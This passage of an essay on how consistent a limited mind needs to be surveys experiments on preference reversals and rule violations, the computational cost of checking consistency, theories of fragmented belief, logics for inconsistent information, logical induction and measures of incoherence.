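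| | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

In the selling auctions, the two kinds of reversal became closer in number, but their total rose from 59 to 61. The same auctions reduced another inconsistency. In the first round, students wanted an average of £1.46 more to give up the long shot than they would pay to get it, and by the sixth round the difference was 53p.

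An auction can correct that second inconsistency because a student who bargains badly loses out. If she asks for too much, she misses a sale at a price she would have been happy with, and she can ask for less next time. But she can't learn from the auction that her price for one bet conflicts with her choice between two bets.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had found that after five rounds of their auction, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the two kinds of reversal had become about equally common. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people were partly copying prices. The second-lowest offer set the price in that auction, so the price was usually low, and people tend to move towards prices they have just seen. They would lower their asking prices most for the long shot, whose value they are least sure of, and this would remove reversals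 even if nobody had noticed a conflict. In Cox and Grether's data, people's asking prices did follow earlier market prices, though some people may also have learnt to be consistent.

People might learn more from months of experience than from an hour in a laboratory. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested young people aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall that hosted fairs for collectors of sports cards. They used the lists of crisps and juice from the earlier study of Oregon schoolchildren. Those who traded cards averaged fewer than two violations, while those who were only visiting the mall averaged about 4.5. Children who reason well may be more likely to take up trading, so the researchers also gave about $25 worth of cards to some of the visitors, chosen only by the hour at which they came.

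About seven months later, the researchers tested those who came back, this time with gum and chocolate bars. Those who had received cards and traded them averaged 2.85 violations, compared with 3.78 for those who had received none and stayed out of the market. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only 104 of the original 277 participants returned, and the comparison leaves out those who did not follow their assigned treatment. List and Millimet conclude from further analysis that trading does make people more consistent, but their randomized comparison is too weak to establish this. If they are right, the effect is more general than anything in the pumping experiments, because trading cards would have improved choices between snacks.

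### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

People can also revise their choices without losing money, after being shown a rule they broke. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested this with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two tickets pay the same amount when it rains, the choice between them should depend only on what they pay when it stays dry. The 29 participants read arguments for and against the rule, and often kept choices that broke it. Their choices were hypothetical, but Steven Humphrey and Nadine-Yasmine Kruse have recently found similar persistence using modern methods.

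In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students in Ohio, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity. For each rule, participants could let it make a decision for them or decide themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their pay. On average, about 85 per cent let the rule decide. Only about 11 per cent did so for deliberately absurd versions, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A", so most were not just agreeing with whatever they saw.

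They then chose between gambles, and accepting a rule did nothing to help them follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could be chance. The researchers showed them each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and let them change either, both or neither:

| Rule accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
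|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| Absurd version of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

Dominance requires people to take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount. It was the most popular of the six rules, yet people left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. They may not have seen why their choices broke it, since the researchers explained it using mixtures of gambles. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last.

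Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which tested a single rule about mixtures and measured how well people resisted tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule 36 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 17 per cent of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. The higher scorers removed conflicts only slightly more often, but they were more likely to do so by dropping the rule. If this holds more widely, more able people who become consistent will not necessarily end up closer to the standard theory than less able people.

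### Mistakes or considered choices

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Ohio experiment made the rules look too appealing, because the absurd versions made the sensible ones more attractive and nothing showed people why they might want to break a rule. Its own experiment, with 237 participants in Bonn, left out the absurd rules and used gambles that gave people a reason to disobey. For example, one gamble offered a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9, while a second offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. Under the dominance rule, the first is better. But a single random number settled both gambles, and for a fifth of the numbers the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing that €30 might knowingly choose the second.

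Participants could then revise everything, whether or not their answers conflicted. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fitted either description, about 70 per cent were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

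This method probably overstates how many people meant to break the rules. Someone may decline to let a rule decide for her because she would rather make her own decisions, not because she disagrees with it. If she also breaks the rule and doesn't revise her choices, perhaps because she is tired, she counts as an intentional violator. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method understates the number, because they offered revisions only to people who had accepted the rule. The experiments suggest that people treat a violation as a mistake when the rule is easy to apply and they see no good reason to break it.

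A re-examination of the Ohio experiment partly supports this. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) found that people regarded their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. Their new experiment, with 451 people, focused on the rule about removing an option, so the finding on transitivity still depends largely on the 41 conflicts from Ohio.

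### How far the repairs reach

People in these experiments mostly corrected only the particular inconsistency they faced. In Ohio, they revised each conflict separately, and the researchers did not test them afterwards on new gambles. Their earlier choices give little reason to expect that they would have done better, since they had accepted a rule in general and then broken it a few minutes later. The auctions at East Anglia brought buying and selling prices closer together but barely changed the conflicts between prices and choices.

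The pumping experiments are the main exception. People who lost money on some bets also changed their answers about other bets, including imaginary ones, so they had learnt more than how to correct one price. But they may have learnt only not to pay too much for long shots. To test this, researchers could use people's preference reversals to take money from them, then offer them the Warwick gambles, which produced circular choices without any prices. Fewer circular choices would suggest that people had learnt to look for conflicts in their preferences, not just to distrust long shots.

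This pattern fits the hypothesis that people evolved kludges, but it also fits any account in which people learn from what hurts them. The proposed defences are a dislike of being exploited, a reluctance to trade, and a reluctance to put numbers on things. The student did notice his loss before he would admit any fault in his answers. But people in Cherry and Shogren's later experiment changed their answers after hearing only made-up examples, so neither a real loss nor resentment at one seems necessary.

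In Chu and Chu's experiment, people had to trade, so they could not protect themselves by refusing. They lost money at first and then changed their answers. The hypothesis that refusing is people's usual defence predicts the early losses, but these are weak evidence for it because the experimenters imposed the trades that caused them.

In ordinary trading, people's reluctance to give up what they own partly protects them. In the first round at East Anglia, the average student would pay £3.93 for the long shot and sell the safer bet for £3.49. A dealer who sold her the long shot, swapped it for the safer bet and then bought the safer bet back would make 44p. If she had paid her selling price of £5.39 for the long shot, he would have made £1.90. These averages include many students whose answers did not conflict, so they are only a rough guide to how much this reluctance saves.

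None of these experiments tested the third defence by letting people decline to name a price. People who are reluctant to name one may just be honest, if they have only a rough range in mind. Suppose the student had said that Bet A was worth between 350 and 600 points. The most Lichtenstein could have been sure of selling it to him for was 350, which is less than the 401 she paid him for B, so her pump would have lost points.

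## How much consistency a limited mind needs

In the revision experiments, people usually repaired a conflict only after someone pointed it out. To find every conflict themselves, they would have to check all their beliefs together, which could take longer than the age of the universe even for a small number of beliefs.

### Why nobody can check everything

Suppose a person's beliefs concern n simple claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. There are then 2^n combinations of true and false claims, and her beliefs are consistent if at least one combination makes all her beliefs true. Three claims give 8 combinations and ten give 1,024. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto (2004), in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, calculate that checking every combination for 100 claims, at a million a second, would take more than 40 quadrillion years.

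The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a more extreme example in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He imagined a computer that checks each combination of true and false in the time light takes to cross a proton. Running for 20 billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe, it would not finish checking whether 138 independent claims are consistent. If a proton is 10^-15 metres across, the computer could check about 1.9 × 10^41 combinations in that time, enough for 137 claims (1.7 × 10^41) but not 138 (3.5 × 10^41). A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more claims.

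Modern programs can often check many thousands of claims for consistency by ruling out large groups of combinations at once instead of trying each one. But in 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that the general problem is NP-complete. One can quickly verify that a proposed combination makes all the beliefs true, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a combination quickly. That method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems, in scheduling and design for instance, that nobody can yet solve quickly in every case. For beliefs that use "all" and "some" freely, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method, fast or slow, gives the right answer in every case.

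### How people look for contradictions

Johnson-Laird and colleagues think that people test a set of statements by trying to imagine one situation in which they are all true. This is easy when the first situation that comes to mind works, as it does here:

- A chair is saleable exactly when it is elegant.
- It is elegant exactly when it is stable.
- It has at least one of two qualities: being saleable and being stable.

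People will probably first imagine a chair that is saleable, elegant and stable, which fits all three statements. Rewording the first two as "unsaleable exactly when inelegant" and "inelegant exactly when unstable" keeps their meaning but brings to mind an unsaleable, inelegant and unstable chair. That chair contradicts the third statement, so people have to start again. Participants were right 97 per cent of the time when the first situation fit all the statements and 39 per cent when it did not. Negative wording can't explain the gap, because both kinds of problem used it equally often.

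People also lose track of what is false in the situations they imagine. Suppose exactly one of these claims is true: the tray is portable, or the tray is not both beautiful and heavy. Could the tray be portable and not beautiful? People tend to say yes, because they imagine a portable tray and forget that the other claim must then be false, which makes the tray both beautiful and heavy. Participants missed contradictions like this between two sentences they had just read. They got 27 per cent of such problems right, against 86 per cent of similar problems in which forgetting what is false does not change the answer.

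A limited mind can cope by keeping beliefs about unrelated subjects apart. If 100 claims fall into ten separate sets of ten, there are only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 combinations to check, which takes about a hundredth of a second at a million a second. But this check misses any conflict between claims in different sets.

### Beliefs in fragments

The philosopher David Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, described such a conflict in his own mind. He used to believe three things about Princeton:

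1. Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
2. The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
3. The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained beliefs 1 and 3, another contained 2 and 3, and each fragment was consistent on its own. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly north-east to south-west.

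This view of the mind is called fragmentation. Lewis counted a claim among his beliefs if it followed from any one fragment. On this account, an inference from a single premise is safe, because one premise can't mix fragments. An inference from several premises is safe only if they all come from the same fragment. Like Kyburg, Lewis denied that people must believe the conjunction of everything they believe, but for a different reason. Kyburg's lottery player can consider all her beliefs at once, whereas Lewis had never considered his together.

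Singer's reader may also have been fragmented before she read his argument, with one principle for rescuing a child from a pond and another for spending money in shops. Reading the argument brings the two principles together. If she is still inconsistent afterwards, fragmentation no longer explains why, unless the fragments separate again when she stops reading.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turn the idea into a theory of decision. In their example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but he has accidentally left a note with the answer within Watson's reach. Watson should look at the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer, with nothing to gain by looking.

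Requiring people to respect only obvious implications would still be too strict for a limited mind. Under this rule, if A obviously implies B, a person would have to find B at least as probable as A. But obvious steps form chains, so anyone with a single set of probabilities would also have to find the last line of a long proof at least as probable as the first, even when nobody could see the connection directly.

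Elga and Rayo therefore give each person several sets of probabilities and a table showing which set she acts on in each situation. Each set obeys the rules of probability by itself. One of their characters knows how to spell "dreamt", and if anyone asked her whether it ends in MT, she would say yes. Yet she can't think of it when she is trying to complete a word that ends in MT. As she follows a train of thought, further batches of obvious logical information become available to her. The theory also treats what to think about next as a choice, so she can have good reason to spend time bringing her beliefs together.

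### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, objects that this kind of explanation is empty. Suppose a man gives directions that fit one of his beliefs about a street and not another. Fragmentation theorists would say that the fragment containing the first belief was active. But on their theory, a fragment counts as active because it guides his behaviour. The explanation then amounts to saying that he acts on a belief whenever he acts on it, and a theorist could invent a fragment afterwards to fit anything he did.

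Psychologists have found that people recall a fact more easily if they have used it recently or if something reminds them of it. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal". But Norby argues that once we have these findings, we can make predictions from them alone and no longer need the fragments. The findings also don't divide memory into neat compartments. A picture of an octopus may remind a person of what she knows about octopuses but not about spiders, even if she stores both in the same memory system.

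Elga and Rayo agree that a table with a separate row for every occasion would be a mere list. They want enough rows to capture a person's reasonable behaviour, but few enough to describe it systematically. I think this answers part of the objection, provided somebody fixes the rows in advance. Suppose a man's directions during one week suggest that he uses one belief when walking and another when driving. We can then predict his directions for the next week, and we might be wrong. Norby is right that the word "fragment" adds little to such a discovery, but Lewis's warning about combining premises holds whatever keeps the beliefs apart. Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but calls them a crude simplification.

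### Answers that must agree where questions overlap

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek (2025) thinks that fragmentation permits too much, since it lets a person believe in one fragment that it is three o'clock and in another that it is not. Hoek instead treats beliefs as answers to questions, some of which contain others. For example, "What date is it?" contains "What month is it?" Two questions overlap if both contain the same smaller question, and a minimally rational person's answers must agree on the overlap. If she has beliefs about the ages of Alice and Bob, and others about the ages of Bob and Carmen, both sets must give the same information about Bob's age.

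A person can hold conflicting beliefs when those beliefs answer questions that do not overlap. In Hoek's example, Joe believes that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party, that the party is on Wednesday, and that he is free on Wednesday. He can hold all three beliefs because each answers a separate question. But if he combines the date of the party with each of the other two beliefs, he gets contradictory answers to the question of whether he must go to a party on Wednesday.

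The model also allows beliefs that run in a circle. Someone could believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. The questions behind the first two beliefs both include Nob's height, but neither belief rules out any particular height for Nob, so they do not disagree about it. Like Abramsky, Hoek compares such cases to Penrose's impossible triangle.

Hoek's model still requires full consistency within any one question, which limits how much it can explain. A question with 100 independent yes-or-no parts has 2^100 complete answers, so a limited mind can meet the requirement only if its questions stay small. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *Idle Questions* that an earlier version of the model has problems very like the ones Hoek set out to solve.

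The theorist also has to decide which question a belief answers. Lewis could be minimally rational with all three beliefs if the third answered "Are the street and the railway parallel?", because it would then overlap with neither of the others. He could not be minimally rational with all three if it answered "Which way do the street and the railway run?", because it would then overlap with both. Norby's worry applies here too, because we could pick the question after seeing what Lewis believed.

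### Reasoning from contradictory beliefs

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a database records both that a train runs on Sundays and that it does not. If the train runs on Sundays, then either it runs on Sundays or the Moon is made of cheese. But the train does not run on Sundays, so the Moon is made of cheese. Anyone who has to work with inconsistent information needs a way to block this argument.

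One remedy is to change the logic. In Graham Priest's logic of paradox, which Lewis discusses, a statement can be true, false or both. Suppose "the train runs on Sundays" is both true and false, and "the Moon is made of cheese" is only false. Then "the train runs on Sundays or the Moon is made of cheese" is true, because its first half is true. "The train does not run on Sundays" is also true. The conclusion that the Moon is made of cheese is not true, so the last step fails to preserve truth and is invalid in this logic.

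This gives up a useful kind of inference. People use the same step when they reason that their keys are either in the car or in a pocket, and aren't in a pocket, so they must be in the car. Lewis also denied that anything could literally be both true and false. He suspected that people avoid absurd conclusions by keeping contradictory beliefs in separate fragments, and that they can use ordinary logic within each one.

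A different remedy keeps ordinary logic but applies it only to a consistent selection of beliefs. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, ranks premises by reliability. The reasoner starts with the most reliable and adds each of the others in turn if it is consistent with those she has already accepted. Suppose she has three reports about a party, from most to least reliable:

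1. Bob was there.
2. Neither Anna nor Bob was there.
3. Anna was there.

She accepts report 1, rejects report 2 and accepts report 3. If she had compared reports 2 and 3 first, she would have rejected report 3 and then had to restore it after rejecting report 2.

When the ranking leaves ties, Roos considers every way of breaking them and accepts only what follows from all of them. Suppose Lewis had trusted belief 3 most and had no view about which of the other two was more reliable. He could have kept 3 with 1 or 3 with 2. Both pairs imply that the street runs east–west or the railway runs north–south, so he would have accepted that. But he later thought neither was true. He needed a new belief, and Roos's method only chooses among existing ones.

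The full method also requires checking consistency for every premise, which brings back the original problem. Roos reduces the work by assuming the premises are consistent until the reasoner derives a contradiction from them.

Programmers can also draw the boundaries themselves. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, divides its statements into contexts called microtheories. Each must be free of contradictions but may contradict another. A context about the real world could contain the claim that vampires do not exist, while one about the novel *Dracula* contains the claim that Dracula is a vampire. More specific contexts inherit claims from general ones, so nobody has to enter the same fact many times. Norby's objection does not apply to Cyc, because the programmers fix the contexts before anyone asks a question. But somebody still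 has to choose the right context, which can be difficult when a question draws on two that conflict.

### When consistent answers are less accurate

A consistent database can also lead to inconsistent beliefs if it leaves questions open. The following example has the same structure as an abstract case in *Typical Models* (Lozinskii, 2011). Suppose we know that exactly two of Ann, Ben and Cat are at home, but not which two. Each person belongs to two of the three possible pairs. Someone who considers each person separately and believes whatever is more likely will believe that all three are at home.

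She can avoid the contradiction by taking her earlier answers into account. Once she has answered that Ann and Ben are at home, she has to answer that Cat is out. This takes more time and memory, and her answers now depend on the order of the questions.

Her consistent answers are also less accurate. If the three pairs are equally likely, her consistent answers contain no mistakes a third of the time and two mistakes the rest of the time, an average of 1.33, while her inconsistent answers always contain exactly one. She therefore does better with the inconsistent answers if she uses each one for a separate purpose. But if she uses them together, for example to decide how many dinners to deliver, she will send three when she knows that only two people are at home.

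### A market that no fast trader can exploit for ever

If inconsistency is dangerous because others can exploit it, an agent needs only enough consistency to stop its rivals from doing so. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) formalises a version of this idea. It describes a market in statements, including mathematical ones, where a share in a statement pays £1 if the statement is true. Each day the agent sets the share prices, which serve as its degrees of belief, while a separate process proves more and more theorems.

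Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. Suppose the process has proved that A implies B, but the agent prices A at 70p and B at 50p. A trader can sell a share in A, buy one in B, and keep the 20p difference. If A is true, so is B, and the payment on B covers what the trader owes on A. If A is false, the trader owes nothing. Either way, the trader makes at least 20p, and it can make the same trade tomorrow unless the agent changes its prices.

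Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Roughly, a trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The researchers proved that logical inductors exist by describing a program for one. The program simulates a growing list of traders, limits their budgets, and sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing.

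In the long run, a logical inductor's prices obey the rules of probability. If a fast program produces an endless list of theorems, the inductor also learns to price each new one close to £1 by the time it appears on the list, even if its proof would take far longer to find. The inductor can also learn when to be uncertain. If no fast trader can find a pattern in certain very distant digits of pi, the price of the claim that such a digit is 7 approaches 10p.

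How consistent an agent must be therefore depends on how much computing power its exploiters have. The agent can leave a pattern of mistakes uncorrected if only a very slow search could reveal it, because the definition protects only against fast traders.

The prices on a particular day may still contradict each other, and there is no general limit on how long the agent will take to correct them. A trader may win an enormous sum in the meantime, as long as its possible winnings have some upper limit. One could even replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the agent would still be a logical inductor. The program that computes the prices is also far too slow for practical use, since it has to simulate the traders it protects itself against. The theory doesn't tell a person how consistent she needs to be this week.

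### Measuring incoherence

She can get a more practical answer by measuring how far she is from coherence. The efficiency index does this for choices, and the philosopher Julia Staffel has studied similar measures for degrees of belief. One is the distance between a person's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. Another is the amount a bookmaker could be sure to win by betting against that person at their own odds. Staffel argues that people who can't become fully coherent can still benefit from getting closer, if they do so in the right way.

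If someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5, a bookmaker could charge her 70p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She would pay £1.20 and get £1 back, whatever the weather. The table compares her with three other people. Each error is the sum of the squared differences between a person's two probabilities and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't).

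| Rain | No rain | Guaranteed loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 20p | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 10p | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0p | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0p | 0.020 | 1.620 |

If she moves straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40, her guaranteed loss and her error fall at every stage, whether it rains or stays dry. She could also become coherent by jumping to 0.90 and 0.10, but her error would more than double if it stayed dry. This is one reason coherent people need not be more accurate, as the survey of economists about prostate cancer illustrated.

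Different measures of incoherence can disagree about which of two people is more incoherent. Suppose one person has a single pair of beliefs that guarantees a loss of 20p, while another has ten pairs that each guarantee a loss of 3p. A bookmaker who can bet on all the pairs takes more from the second person, but one who can bet on only a single pair takes more from the first. How much a person's incoherence matters therefore depends partly on how many of their beliefs a rival can exploit.

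### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

People can also avoid guaranteed losses without ranking everything they might choose. Someone who can't compare a job in Paris with one in Rome is safe if she never takes an option she likes less than one she has turned down. She has to remember some of the options she has turned down, but not all of them. If she has turned down the Paris job both with and without an extra £100, she can forget the lower offer, because any option she likes less than the lower offer is also one she likes less than the higher offer.

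A more cautious rule requires no memory of past offers. The AI researcher John Wentworth compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and can veto any trade. Suppose one member cares about career and prefers Paris, another cares about the weather and prefers Rome, and both welcome money. The committee will not swap either city for the other. It accepts a trade only if no member loses and at least one gains, so no series of trades can leave any member worse off.

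But the committee also turns down trades that would help it. Suppose it receives two offers:

| | Effect on career | Effect on weather |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | +5 | −1 |
| Second trade | −1 | +5 |

A different member vetoes each trade, although the two trades together would leave both members 4 points better off. The members could secure this gain by agreeing in advance to accept both. A committee that made many such agreements would start to act as if it had a fixed rate of exchange between career and weather. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that missed gains give agents a reason to complete their preferences. Missed trades may therefore push an agent towards a single ranking more than the trades it makes do.

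The idea that people have evolved defences against exploitation has also led to a tentative suggestion about AI, which its proposer was careful not to endorse. Since nobody knows how to write a flawless ranking of outcomes for an AI system to follow, its designers might instead build in rules like the ones above, so that the system would avoid exploiting itself even if its preferences were flawed. Such rules would stop some kinds of waste, but they would not make the system's aims good, and a system with harmful aims would do more damage if it wasted less.

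### Where partial consistency fails

Keeping beliefs apart works badly when a new plan brings them together. Suppose again that a person has ten sets of ten claims and can check a million combinations a second. Checking two sets together takes about a second, checking three takes about 18 minutes, and checking five takes about 36 years. A plan that combines familiar beliefs in a new way can therefore rely on beliefs that conflict, even though neither experience nor a quick check has revealed the conflict. Lewis could have used either of his pictures of Princeton for years without trouble, but he could not have drawn a map that combined them.

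A capable adversary can search for these combinations. A shopkeeper who sees a customer once a week will probably never find the circle in her preferences, but a company that can try thousands of offers on millions of customers has a much better chance, even if it does not know why an offer works. Habits that protect her from ordinary salesmen may fail against such a company, because it can keep changing its offers until it finds some that do not make her suspicious.

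Many of these repairs depend on small losses, so when the stakes are high, they don't help someone who loses everything the first time. The people in the pumping experiments changed their answers after losing a little money. A logical inductor corrects its prices because traders would otherwise keep winning, but it may lose any finite amount first.

Johnson-Laird and colleagues describe a case of this kind from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Engineers would not believe that the reactor had been destroyed, even though firemen showed them pieces of graphite from inside it. Three claims were in conflict: the reactor was intact, an intact reactor would leave no graphite outside, and there was graphite outside. Three claims have only eight combinations of true and false, so a lack of computing power can't explain why the engineers kept believing the reactor was intact.

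Before a decision on that scale, people can check the few beliefs it depends on, even though they can't check all the others. Ten claims have only 1,024 combinations of true and false, which a computer can go through almost instantly. People working in their heads are less reliable, as the problem about the tray shows, so they should write the claims down and ask somebody else to look for a contradiction.
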